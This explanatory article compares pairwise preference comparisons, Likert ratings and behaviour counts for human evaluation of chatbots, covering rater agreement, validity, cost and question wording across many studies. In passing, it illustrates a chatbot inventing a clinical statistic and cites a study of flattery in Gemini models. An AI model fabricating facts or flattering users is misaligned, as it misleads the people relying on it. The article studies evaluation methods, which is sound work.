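# Human preference comparisons and Likert ratings for evaluating conversational AI, and how far raters agree

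## How people are asked to judge chatbots

In human evaluation of conversational AI, people called raters judge chatbots' replies, nearly always in one of two formats. In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two replies (or two whole conversations) and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In a Likert rating, a rater reads a single reply or conversation and scores it on a short ordered scale, usually 1 to 5, for a quality such as helpfulness. Developers use the results to rank chatbots and to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. Researchers also use them to check automatic scoring methods.

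### Why there is no answer key

A computer can grade arithmetic by checking the answer and code by running it, but most conversation has no correct answer to check a reply against. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I have a job interview tomorrow and I can't sleep." Reply A is "Get up for twenty minutes, read something dull under a low lamp, and go back to bed when you feel drowsy. One short night rarely ruins an interview." Reply B is "That sounds miserable, and it's very common. Do you want to talk through the part of tomorrow that worries you most?" Both replies are good, but they share almost no words.

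Researchers did try to make an answer key, by having a person write a reference reply and scoring the chatbot's reply by its resemblance to it. BLEU and ROUGE, two measures from machine translation and summarisation, count shared words and phrases. BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings. If the reference were A, B would score badly even if it were just as good. *MPCEval* (2026), a benchmark for conversations among several speakers, argues that such measures assume one correct reply and mark down good replies that differ from it. Consistent with this, *Lexara-RF* (2026) reports weak to moderate correlations with human judgement for a chatbot that answers questions about charts and data, even though such questions have firmer answers than questions about insomnia. The correlations were 0.18 for BLEU, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.46 for BERTScore, where 1 would be a perfect match and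 0 no relation.

Some questions allow a wider range of good replies than others. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) contrasts "Who makes the best Caesar salad?", which has many valid replies, with "How to make a Caesar salad?", which the paper treats as having a well-defined one. That seems a little strong, since cooks disagree about whether to include anchovies, but the second question does allow less variation. Reference replies become more useful as a conversation gets closer to a task.

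*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that human evaluation costs over $1,000 per thousand judgements and takes days, while grading by an AI model costs $10 to $50 and takes hours. These are rough ranges from earlier studies. The same comparison gives human evaluation a correlation of exactly 1.0 by definition, because the other methods' correlations are measured against human labels. Research contests also use human ratings as the standard. In the one that *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes, entrants built automatic measures for up to ten qualities of a conversation, and the organisers scored each measure by how closely its ranking matched the human one. This kind of scoring doesn't detect flaws in the human ratings, and it rewards automatic measures that reproduce them.

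### One exchange, judged both ways

In the pairwise format, often called an A/B test, a rater sees the sleepless job-seeker's message and both replies side by side, without being told which chatbot wrote which. Asked which reply is better, this rater picks A. That choice doesn't show whether both replies were excellent or both poor, or how much better the rater thought A was. If 64 out of 100 raters pick A, then A has a win rate of 64%.

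In the Likert format, the rater sees one reply at a time and answers the question "How helpful is this reply?" on a scale from 1 (not at all helpful) to 5 (extremely helpful). This rater gives A a 4 and B a 3. Because each reply gets its own score, a researcher can compare it with replies to quite different messages. However, each rater has to decide what a 4 means, and raters may decide differently. Someone might also give both replies a 4 and still pick A without hesitation when asked to choose.

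The best-known public use of the comparison is Arena, a website where anyone can type a message, read replies from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one. Before releasing a model, AI laboratories run the same test privately, paying raters to compare it with the model it would replace. Researchers have also extended the format beyond chat, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) lists web search and coding among its uses.

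Academic studies use ratings more often, especially when experts judge answers on several qualities. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counselling, three clinicians rated every answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, added a three-level safety flag and guessed whether a person or a machine had written it. Some studies combine ratings with preference comparisons. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), participants rated replies and stated a preference at each of 23 turns of a conversation.

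The qualities that raters judge and the scales they use have never been well standardised. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 recent chatbot papers and found 21 differently named qualities, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. The nine papers that had raters judge fluency used four different scales (0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10), so a score of 2 could be the top mark or close to the bottom.

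### Thurstone and Likert

Both formats predate the computer. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen or a child's drawing. He asked only which of two specimens was better and built the scale from the proportion of times each was chosen. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that one person, shown the same pair on different days, does not always choose the same way, because the impression a specimen makes fluctuates. These fluctuations often reverse the choice when two specimens are close in quality but rarely do when they are far apart, so the rate of reversal helps show how far apart they are.

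In the simplest of Thurstone's five cases, impressions of all specimens fluctuate equally and independently. The distance between two specimens is then the normal deviate of the winning proportion multiplied by the square root of 2 (about 1.414), because each comparison involves two fluctuating impressions. The normal deviate is the point on a bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations above the mean. For the 64% who preferred A, the deviate is 0.36, so A stands about half a unit above B, where one unit is the spread of impressions of a single reply. At 50% the distance is zero. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called this unit "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method still allows formal checks of internal consistency.

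Rensis Likert, an American social psychologist, published the other format in 1932 as a way of measuring attitudes. His respondents rated each of a series of statements on five steps from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve". Later users mostly changed the wording to disagreement and agreement. One statement with its five steps is a Likert item. A Likert scale, strictly speaking, is a set of these items (usually eight or more) about one attitude, with the answers summed or averaged into a single score. For a chatbot, a helpfulness scale might include "The reply dealt with what I asked", "I could act on this reply" and, scored in reverse, "I was no better off after reading it". Combining the answers is meant to reduce the effect of quirks in any one item's wording.

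Chatbot evaluators seldom combine several rating items into a scale. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 135 papers on computer-generated text and found 37 that reported using Likert scales. Only one combined its items into a scale. The others analysed each item separately, which is what "Likert rating" has come to mean in this field. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) is one exception. It measures factual accuracy, comprehensibility and user satisfaction with several 1-to-5 items each, and combines the items before any further analysis.

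Summing item scores can also make contradictory answers look like neutral ones. In *If Gordon Allport was right*, Toomela (2025) uses two items from a well-known personality test, one about really enjoying talking to people and one about getting little pleasure from it. Each answer scores 0 to 4, with the second item reversed. Someone who is neutral on both scores 2 plus 2, which gives the same total as the 4 plus 0 scored by someone who contradicts themselves by strongly agreeing with both.

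### Agreeing and being right

Any such number is reliable if another rater, or the same rater a week later, would produce the same one, and valid if it tracks the quality it is named after. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) takes this distinction from measurement theory of the 1950s and argues that people who test AI agents have blurred it. They report a single "success" score for work that has at least three separate aspects: whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed policy, and whether it made the right decision about committing to an action.

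An unreliable measure cannot be valid, because scores that vary at random don't track anything, but a reliable measure can still be invalid. A third reply to the job-seeker might read: "Drink a glass of warm milk. Clinical trials show it cuts the time to fall asleep by 40%." The chatbot made up the figure. Ten raters score the reply for accuracy without looking up the trials, and all ten give it a 5. They agree perfectly, but they have measured how convincing the reply sounds. Adding ninety more raters who also don't check would only make the wrong score more stable.

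*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) concerns AI models that grade other AI models. The graders were supposed to count false claims, but the scoring counted any statement that clashed with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake was penalized for that mistake. Three capable graders all reproduced the error under this scoring. Because the error affected some systems more than others, it biased the comparison, which is worse than adding noise.

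Human raters can also treat two qualities as one. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, five people judged 73 replies and treated refusing a request and not flattering the user as nearly the same thing. An AI grader found the two almost unrelated in the same replies (a correlation of 0.07). The panel was small, and its members knew the study's hypotheses. The paper leaves open whether untrained people ought to separate the two. Still, scores labeled "flattery" would have partly measured refusals, and calculating agreement between raters would not have revealed this.

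Validity needs evidence beyond agreement. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports that 19 outside experts marked sample conversations and that its automatic grader matched their majority verdict 83.3% of the time. The study also asked the experts whether each measure was relevant and whether the sample conversations really tested it, on the grounds that agreement about a score does not establish what the score measures.

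### What goes into a single rating

Our rater gave B a 3. It is tempting to read that as a fact about B, but the mark has four parts, which add to or subtract from the average mark across all raters and replies:

rating = average + quality of the reply + severity of the rater + this rater's taste + chance

Suppose the average rating is 3.5. Reply B is somewhat better than most, which adds 0.5. This rater is strict with everyone, which subtracts 0.7, and dislikes being answered with a question, which subtracts another 0.6 from B but would not affect A's rating. The rater also happened to read B just after a very bad reply, which adds 0.3. The total is 3.0. A milder rater with no objection to questions might well have given B a 4 or a 5.

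Strictness is the easiest part of rater disagreement to see, because it affects a rater's marks as a whole. Finch and Choi took 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot contest for universities, with 20 for each user rating from 1 to 5. One of the two authors then rated the same conversations and gave 36 ones and only 3 fives. Counting 1 and 2 as low, users rated 40 conversations low and the author rated 56 low. If they had differed only in strictness, they would have agreed on low or high for 84 of the 100. The agreement reported in the paper works out to about 60, compared with 49 expected by chance, so most of the disagreement was about which conversations were good.

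The remaining disagreement comes from taste and chance, which are hard to tell apart. If a rater gives B a single, oddly low mark, the cause could be a settled dislike or a passing lapse. Only a second rating by the same person can separate the two, and few studies collect one. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on simulated ratings of language learners' replies, combines them, as is usual. In its simulated human ratings, 62% of the variation comes from the replies themselves, 10% from rater severity, and the remaining 28% from taste and chance together. These proportions are made up for teaching, and real ones vary a good deal. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in language teaching, attributes 27% to 33% of the variation in practitioners' ratings to severity and takes the rest as evidence that the practitioners share a sense of quality. That conclusion does not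 follow, because the rest also includes taste and chance, which the paper's model does not separate out.

Researchers who study exam marking model a rater's taste separately from their overall severity. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) has one term for a rater's average severity, another for that rater's severity towards a particular candidate, and a third for how much this candidate-specific severity varies between candidates.

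The four parts call for different remedies. The effect of chance shrinks as more raters judge the same reply. Differences in severity cancel out if the same raters score every chatbot. They also mostly cancel out in a pairwise comparison, since a strict rater is strict with both replies. Thurstone had similarly noticed that a rater in a generous mood judges both handwriting specimens more favorably. The quality part reflects more than quality because it includes whatever the raters have in common, even shared mistakes such as the error of the ten raters who believed the milk statistic.

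Differences in taste make ratings harder to pool. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's choices as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. People who talk to chatbots at night may well be split in this way. If half of them want advice and give B a 2, and the other half want company and give it a 5, B's average is 3.5, a score none of them would have given.

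## Choosing between comparisons, rating scales and behaviour counts

Developers who train chatbots on human judgements mostly collect pairwise comparisons, assuming these are more reliable than ratings. Decent evidence supports this for some kinds of text, but the evidence for chatbot replies is mixed. Considering only these two formats also leaves out a third, the behaviour count, in which a rater marks each reply yes or no for a defined behaviour, such as "contradicts something the chatbot wrote earlier", and the researcher calculates the share of replies marked yes.

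### The case for comparisons

To rate replies consistently, a rater has to keep the same personal standard from one reply to the next. Choosing between two replies doesn't require this, just as most people can tell which of two suitcases is heavier, though few can say what either weighs.

*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) reports three evaluations of computer-written text, each run once with ratings and once with comparisons. The texts were Wikipedia passages in which software had chosen the names and pronouns for people, wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, and short descriptions of pictures. Raters judged clarity and fluency. In the comparison version they moved a slider towards the text they thought was better, and moved it further if their preference was stronger, which gave more information than a plain choice would.

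Raters agreed more about clarity when they compared texts. On Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (raters rank the systems in unrelated orders) to 1 (they all give the same order), agreement on clarity rose from 0.54 to 0.72 for the Wikipedia passages, from 0.50 to 0.63 for the forecasts and from 0.47 to 0.57 for the picture descriptions. Agreement on fluency hardly changed, going from 0.76 to 0.73, 0.53 to 0.54 and 0.68 to 0.65 for the same three sets of texts. Perhaps raters already had a steady sense of what fluent English is and needed the second text only when judging clarity.

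Belz and Kow also found statistically significant differences between more pairs of systems with comparisons, but unequal numbers of trials weaken that result. Raters did 2.5 times as many trials in the comparison version for the forecasts, and 3.5 times as many for the pictures. Only the Wikipedia evaluation had equal numbers, with 300 trials in each version, and comparisons there found seven more significant differences in clarity and three fewer in fluency.

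The picture descriptions show how badly a rating scale can fail. When raters scored them on a slider without numbers, the clarity scores depended more on who was rating than on which system had written the description. When raters compared descriptions instead, the rater no longer had a significant effect on clarity, as one would expect if a rater's severity mostly cancels out in a comparison.

### What a choice throws away

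Ratings seem to contain all the information that comparisons do, and more, since a 4 for A and a 3 for B already show that A won.

A choice between two replies discards how much better one seemed, and the sleepless job-seeker example shows how many more raters this can require. When 64 of 100 raters chose A, Thurstone's method put A half a unit above B. If the same 100 people had instead scored both replies on a fine-grained scale, with the same fluctuating impressions, the average gap would have been 0.5 units with a standard error of 0.14, or 3.5 standard errors from zero. The 64 choices are 14 percentage points above an even split with a standard error of 5 points, or only 2.8 standard errors. It would take about 160 people choosing to match 100 people scoring.

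So comparisons work better than ratings only if choosing is less noisy than scoring. In this example, choosing would have to be about a quarter less noisy, enough for 68 of the 100 to pick A.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people make fewer errors when they compare items directly than when they score each one. They gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, with 100 workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker either to estimate a number for each item or to pick the item with the larger number from each pair. They then converted the estimates into choices and counted the errors. For distances between American cities, 46% of the converted choices were wrong, against 17% of the direct ones. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 18% and 6%. Direct choices had fewer errors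 in all seven tasks and took less time, so people evidently don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting.

However, most of these tasks had right answers. The two most like judging a chatbot were rating advertising taglines and rating how relevant images were to a search. For these, "error" meant disagreement among the workers, and the gap was small: 29% against 31% for taglines, and 22% against 27% for images.

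Shah and colleagues also worked out what the choice of format should depend on. Suppose researchers want to estimate the quality of *d* chatbots from *n* ratings, spread evenly, and each rating has noise with standard deviation σ. The average squared error per chatbot is then

error = *d* × σ² / *n*

With 10 chatbots, 1,000 ratings and a σ of 1 point, the mean squared error is 0.01, so a typical estimate is off by 0.1 points. For comparisons under Thurstone's model, the error grows with the number of chatbots and shrinks with the number of judgements in the same way. Which format is more accurate therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is, and not on the number of chatbots or judgements.

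The theorem doesn't give the break-even point, though. It only places the comparison error between a lower and an upper bound, which depend on κ, the chance that the best possible item beats the worst multiplied by the chance that it loses. Even when κ is at its maximum of 0.25, the upper bound is 400,000 times the lower one.

The researchers recommend piloting both formats on a few items whose true values are known. When they pooled five workers per format, comparisons had roughly half the squared error of estimates for city distances and slightly less error for the pitch of piano notes. The two formats had nearly the same error for counting spelling mistakes (0.358 for comparisons, 0.350 for estimates). Comparisons ranked the items better in all three tasks, so the case for using them is stronger when a researcher needs only the order of the items, not how far apart they are.

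Another drawback of comparisons is that the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs, though evaluators don't have to run them all. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that comparing every item with one common opponent gives an error of the same order as comparing all pairs. Comparing them in a chain (first with second, second with third, and so on) is less accurate, and gets worse as the chain gets longer. The common opponent shouldn't be far better than everything else, since a chatbot that wins nearly every time provides little information about the losers.

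### Five methods and three kinds of difference

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared the formats on four chatbots that are now of only historical interest. The main one was Facebook's BlenderBot, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other three each differed from it in one respect. One had no minimum reply length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one had learned from Reddit posts without further training on conversations.

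The study used five methods:

- Reply-by-reply comparison: the rater chats, sees two candidate replies at each turn and picks one, and the conversation continues from there.
- Whole-conversation comparison: the rater reads two finished conversations that other people had with the chatbots.
- Self-chat comparison: the same, except that each chatbot has been talking to itself.
- Reply-by-reply marks: the rater chats with one chatbot and ticks whether each reply is, for instance, engaging.
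- Final rating: the same rater gives that chatbot 1 to 5 at the end.

The researchers expected the full BlenderBot to be the best of the four, so they counted a higher win rate for it as greater sensitivity. To get win rates out of the two single-chatbot methods, they repeatedly drew ratings of two chatbots at random and counted how often BlenderBot's was higher. These are the results for the question of which chatbot the rater would prefer for a long conversation:

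| BlenderBot against | Reply-by-reply comparison | Whole-conversation comparison | Self-chat comparison | Reply-by-reply marks | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | **82%** | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller version | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | **60%** |
| Version without conversation training | **93%** | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

No method worked best in every case. The version without conversation training often made little sense in context, which people easily notice while talking to it. Differences in length are easy to see when two whole conversations are side by side. The smaller model was slightly worse but not obviously different. For that model, the plain 1-to-5 rating worked best, though by a small margin and with fewer than 70 ratings per chatbot on average.

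The 93% is high partly because Smith and colleagues counted each conversation as a win for the chatbot that won more of its turns. Under that rule, a chatbot that wins three out of five turns in every conversation has a win rate of 100%, even though it won only 60% of the turns. Counting turns separately lowers the 93% to 82%, which is still the highest in its row.

More worryingly, a sensitive method may not be valid. If raters like long replies partly for their length, a side-by-side view that draws attention to length will raise the win rate of longer replies without measuring quality any better.

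The study also found that ratings depended heavily on the day the researchers collected them, probably because different people were working. To make the ratings comparable, the researchers had to run all four chatbots at the same time. A team that compares June ratings of its new chatbot with March ratings of the old one may be measuring a change in raters.

On the other hand, ratings took less rater time. They took about 4.4 hours per chatbot and covered three questions at once (preference, humanness and interestingness), while comparisons took about 6 hours per pair of chatbots for each question. At those rates, evaluating four chatbots on all three questions would take about 18 hours with ratings and over 100 with comparisons of every pair. The samples were not equally precise, so these totals are only a rough guide to each method's efficiency.

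### Counting what chatbots do

Knowing that a chatbot contradicts itself in one reply out of twenty is more useful to a developer than knowing that it has a low rating for consistency. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduces ABC-Eval, a method based on counting such behaviours, and tests it against ratings and comparisons.

Students held 400 conversations of about 30 turns each with four chatbots. Paid raters who had not taken part then gave every conversation 40 labels. Sixteen labels were for behaviours, such as ignoring the user, getting a fact wrong or showing empathy. The other 24 came from judging eight qualities (including relevance, grammar and overall quality) in three ways: a Likert rating of every reply, a Likert rating of the whole conversation, and a comparison of two whole conversations.

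A second rater labeled 100 of the conversations again. Raters agreed more on most of the behaviours than on most of the ratings and comparisons, which were about equally reliable. One exception was overall quality, on which raters agreed more when comparing than when rating whole conversations.

Some of the agreement on behaviours came from simplifying the tasks and training the raters. In the first pilot, raters handled between four and nine labels per task and hardly agreed (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Cutting each task to between one and four labels raised alpha from 0.39 to 0.50 among raters with graduate-level education. In the main study, raters also had to complete three practice conversations per task, with corrections, and nearly match the answer key on the last one. Raters might well agree more on rating scales too after that much practice.

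The researchers then counted how many differences between chatbots each format could detect. Four chatbots make six pairs, so there are 48 possible differences across eight qualities and 96 across sixteen behaviours. The first column below totals the paper's results at the usual 5% significance level, and the last assumes pay of $20 an hour.

| Format | Differences detected | Median time | Cost for 400 conversations |
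|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour counts, 16 behaviours | 53 of 96 | 25.6 minutes | $3,414 |
| Likert rating of every reply | 26 of 48 | 19.9 minutes | $2,658 |
| Likert rating of the conversation | 18 of 48 | 2.8 minutes | $374 |
| Comparison of two conversations | 6 of 48 | 4.4 minutes per pair | $290 |

Comparisons did very badly here, detecting only six differences in 48 tests. Even if the chatbots had been identical, 48 tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms. Each pair of chatbots was compared only 32 times, and without ties, one of them has to win 23 of the 32 to reach significance. The ratings came from equally small samples (32 conversations per chatbot), but they also captured the size of each difference, which a simple choice doesn't record.

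After testing all sixteen behaviours, Finch and colleagues kept a smaller set that takes 15.2 minutes per conversation. They still recommend whole-conversation ratings for overall quality because these take so little time, and suggest adding behaviour counts for the specific strengths and weaknesses a researcher cares about.

Counting behaviours seems right to methodologists who want a diagnosis, but counts have limits. Someone has to think of each behaviour in advance. Rare behaviours also produce too few marks to separate chatbots. The four chatbots here almost never insulted anyone, and the count of antisocial replies detected no differences between them. A count also gives every instance the same weight, so inventing a drug dose and inventing a film's release year would each add one factual error.

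### The same replies in two formats

Comparisons and ratings can disagree about which reply is better, which suggests that they don't measure the same thing. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences*, using replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Raters scored single replies from 1 to 7. Separately, raters saw the same replies in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into choices, with the higher-rated reply winning and equal ratings counting as a tie. Across 500 pairs, the two formats disagreed 59.4% of the time.

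Most of that figure comes from ties. The formats match only if they give the same one of three results, so a tie in one and a narrow win in the other counts as a full disagreement. The 500 pairs break down like this:

- Same winner in both formats: 27.3%
- Tie in both formats: 13.3%
- Tie in one format and a winner in the other: 45.0%
- Opposite winners: 14.2%

Ratings produce ties easily. About 80% of the replies scored above 4, where only three scores were possible, and 41% of pairs tied.

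Leaving out every pair with a tie, the two formats produced the same winner 66% of the time, which is still poor when chance would give 50%. But raters also disagree when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues measured this for comparisons by checking one rater against the majority of three others, with half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between the two formats was 63.1%, from 40.6% full agreement plus half of the 45.0% of pairs where only one format gave a tie. So switching formats seems to have caused about as much disagreement as switching raters.

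In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people use both formats, which is a better design for this question. Thirty-three graduate students judged 720 pairs of chatbot replies, with two students assigned to each pair. They compared the replies and, at a separate time, rated each one from 1 to 5. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices, chance-corrected agreement between raters was 0.38, against 0.40 for direct comparisons. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that comparisons are simply more reliable, at least for student raters given deliberately general instructions about what "quality" means.

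Raters agreed with themselves across formats a little better than they agreed with each other (0.50 after correcting for chance). But the pairs that caused strong disagreement in each format overlapped by only about a quarter, so a reply that is hard to rate may be easy to compare, or vice versa. Nobody did the same format twice, so some of the difference between formats could be ordinary day-to-day inconsistency.

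The choice of format can also change which chatbot looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained two systems to select the best of 64 Alpaca replies, one on an AI model's comparisons and the other on the same model's ratings. Human raters then judged both against an older OpenAI model. When the raters compared replies, the system trained on comparisons improved on plain Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When they rated replies individually, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points. With 553 test questions, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.7-point difference under ratings is best treated as a tie, whereas the system trained on comparisons had a clear lead when raters compared replies.

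### Recovering a known order

Neither agreement nor sensitivity shows whether a format gets the right answer. To test this, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, used answers deliberately written to differ in quality. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client memo or analyzing a court order. The prompts varied the answers' depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance. Then 51 practicing American lawyers judged the answers without knowing which standard each was written to.

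The alternative to comparisons here was a rubric, a checklist of points that a good answer to that particular task should contain, with marks for each point and deductions for errors. A rubric is closer to a behaviour count than to a Likert rating, so the result doesn't settle whether comparisons work better than 1-to-5 scales.

Comparisons were much more accurate than rubric scores and took less time. When comparing answers, the lawyers preferred the higher-quality one 66.9% of the time. They gave it the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time, not far above chance. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.7. When Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgements on each task, the resulting rankings had an average correlation with the intended order of 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics.

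The jump from 67% to 0.91 comes from pooling. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels on each task. If each is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling didn't fix the rubrics because noise was less of a problem for them. On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, answers of different quality got the same marks. The rubrics mostly didn't cover what made the excellent answers excellent, and a different rubric might have done better.

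However, the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. To test how much length mattered, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 pairs they had already judged. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than it. The share preferring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The researchers split the original advantage into two parts, on the assumption that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

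- Part that goes with length: (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points
- Part that remains: 70.3 − 50 − 13.3 = 7.0 points

About 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 44% to 94%. The model implies that they would have picked the excellent answer 57% of the time if lengths had been balanced. The association with length may not all be bias, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and rewriting an answer to make it longer may improve it in other ways. The 66% also doesn't measure how much of the comparisons' lead over rubrics was associated with length, because nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

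### Which format for which question

Comparisons are usually quicker per judgement and protect against differences in how harshly raters score, but they don't reliably produce better agreement about chatbot replies. The question a study has to answer is a better guide to which format to use. The costs below come from particular studies and would change with conversation length and rater expertise.

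| What is to be learned | Format that suits it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chatbots people prefer overall | Comparison of whole conversations, with a check on length | About 6 rater-hours per pair and question in the study by Smith and colleagues |
| Whether one chatbot makes less sense in the flow of a conversation | Reply-by-reply comparison by the person chatting | About 5.7 rater-hours per pair and question in the same study |
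| How several chatbots score on overall quality | Likert rating of whole conversations, with all chatbots rated over the same days | 2.8 minutes per 30-turn conversation for eight qualities, as Finch and colleagues measured it |
| How often a chatbot makes a particular kind of mistake | Behaviour count | 15 minutes per 30-turn conversation for the reduced ABC-Eval set, plus training for raters |
| Which of two long expert answers is better | Comparison by experts, with lengths balanced | 1.9 minutes per comparison for the lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues |
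| Which required points an expert answer missed | Task-specific rubric | 4.7 minutes per answer in the same study, plus expert time to write the rubric |
| Whether a result depends on the format | Ratings and comparisons of the same replies | The cost of both |

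## Setting the question, the conversation and the raters

Whichever format a team picks, it has to write a question, decide what raters read or do before answering, and recruit the raters. Any of these decisions can change which chatbot ranks highest.

### Wording the question

ACUTE-Eval, a method from Facebook's AI laboratory, shows raters two whole conversations side by side and asks one question about the two highlighted speakers. In *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019), Li, Weston and Roller reported that 81.5% of raters agreed on an answer to "Which speaker is more interesting to talk to?" but only 69.6% agreed on the opposite question, "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" The researchers tested 13 wordings covering four qualities and kept the one that produced the most agreement for each quality.

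| Quality | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" (87.5%) | "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?" (82.5%) |
| Interesting | Suppose one speaker is interesting and one boring: which is the interesting one? (86.7%) | "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" (69.6%) |
| Human | "Which speaker sounds more human?" (76.9%) | Suppose one is a person and one a bot: which is the person? (71.4%) |
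| Knowledgeable | Suppose one speaker is knowledgeable and one ignorant: which is the knowledgeable one? (100%) | "Which speaker is more well-informed?" (85.0%) |

Testing wordings this way removes confusing questions, and publishing them lets later studies use the same questions. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reused the exact phrasings for that reason. The BlenderBot win rates in the previous section come from the long-conversation question.

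The evidence for these winners is weak, though. Each wording got about 20 judgements, all on a single hand-picked pair of conversations. Agreement is the share of raters who gave the more popular answer, so twenty people flipping coins would reach 59% on average. The widest gap for any quality, 86.7% against 69.6%, is only about 1.3 standard errors.

The test pair was also easy to tell apart, because one was a person and the other was a weak chatbot that kept repeating itself. A question's wording could do well by drawing attention to repetition, and then be useless for comparing two good chatbots. Li and colleagues caution that high agreement doesn't guarantee that raters understand a question as the researcher meant it.

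Two clear questions can also produce opposite results. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) showed 100 students pairs of answers to questions from online forums, one written by an AI model and one by a real user. The students said which answer looked more like a real user's work, and which they would rather like or endorse. Across 134 pairs, most students thought the AI answer looked more like a real user's work in 6.7% of cases, but most preferred it in 60.4%. After the researchers used software to trim over-explained passages from the AI answers, the figures were 31.1% and 67.4% across 132 pairs.

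So the AI would have lost heavily in a study that asked only about humanness and won in one that asked only about preference. Both questions were on the same page, so answering one may have affected the other, and forum answers aren't conversations. Still, a gap of more than 50 points is hard to attribute to page layout. A team deciding whether to release an assistant should ask raters something close to that decision, such as which of the two they would use again, rather than rely on which sounds more human.

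### Points, labels and ties

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reviews research on rating scales in general and calls the findings on how many points to use inconclusive. The numbers printed next to the points do affect people's answers. In one experiment the review cites, people answered more positively on a 7-point scale numbered from −3 to +3 than on one numbered from 1 to 7, perhaps because a −2 looks like a harsher verdict than a 2.

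In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), 12 graduate students scored the same 150 items on three numeric ranges, and their scores agreed most closely with those of AI graders on the 0 to 5 range. This supports using 0 to 5 when the human scores will serve to check an AI grader, but it doesn't show that people judge better on that range.

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, compared four ways of scoring chatbot replies to 50 Reddit conversations, with 40 paid raters for each method. One was an ordinary 1-to-6 rating. In two others, raters gave each chatbot reply a number relative to that of a reference reply. The reference's number was always 100 in one version and set by a formula in the other. In the fourth, raters ranked the replies from best to worst.

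The first two columns of numbers below give intraclass correlations (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from the replies and not from raters or chance. The last column gives the correlation between readability and coherence ratings.

| Method | ICC, readability | ICC, coherence | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Number relative to a reference of 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
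| Number relative to a calculated reference | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales are more reliable than Likert ratings. But their continuous scales also came with a scored reference, so either feature could explain the improvement. (The paper marks the 0.95 as not statistically significant.) The last column shows that raters who started from a reference score rated readability and coherence much the same, as they would if they stayed close to that score for both, so they may have become more consistent by making fewer distinctions.

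The paper also reports that raters with no experience of this kind of task agreed more than experienced ones, though this would be an odd reason to recruit inexperienced raters. The agreement coefficients seem to measure how reliable a group's average rating is, since splitting a group in two usually lowered the coefficient for both parts. Larger groups have steadier averages, and the inexperienced group was larger in all four methods (33 raters against 7 in one of them). That accounts for some of the difference, though probably not all of it.

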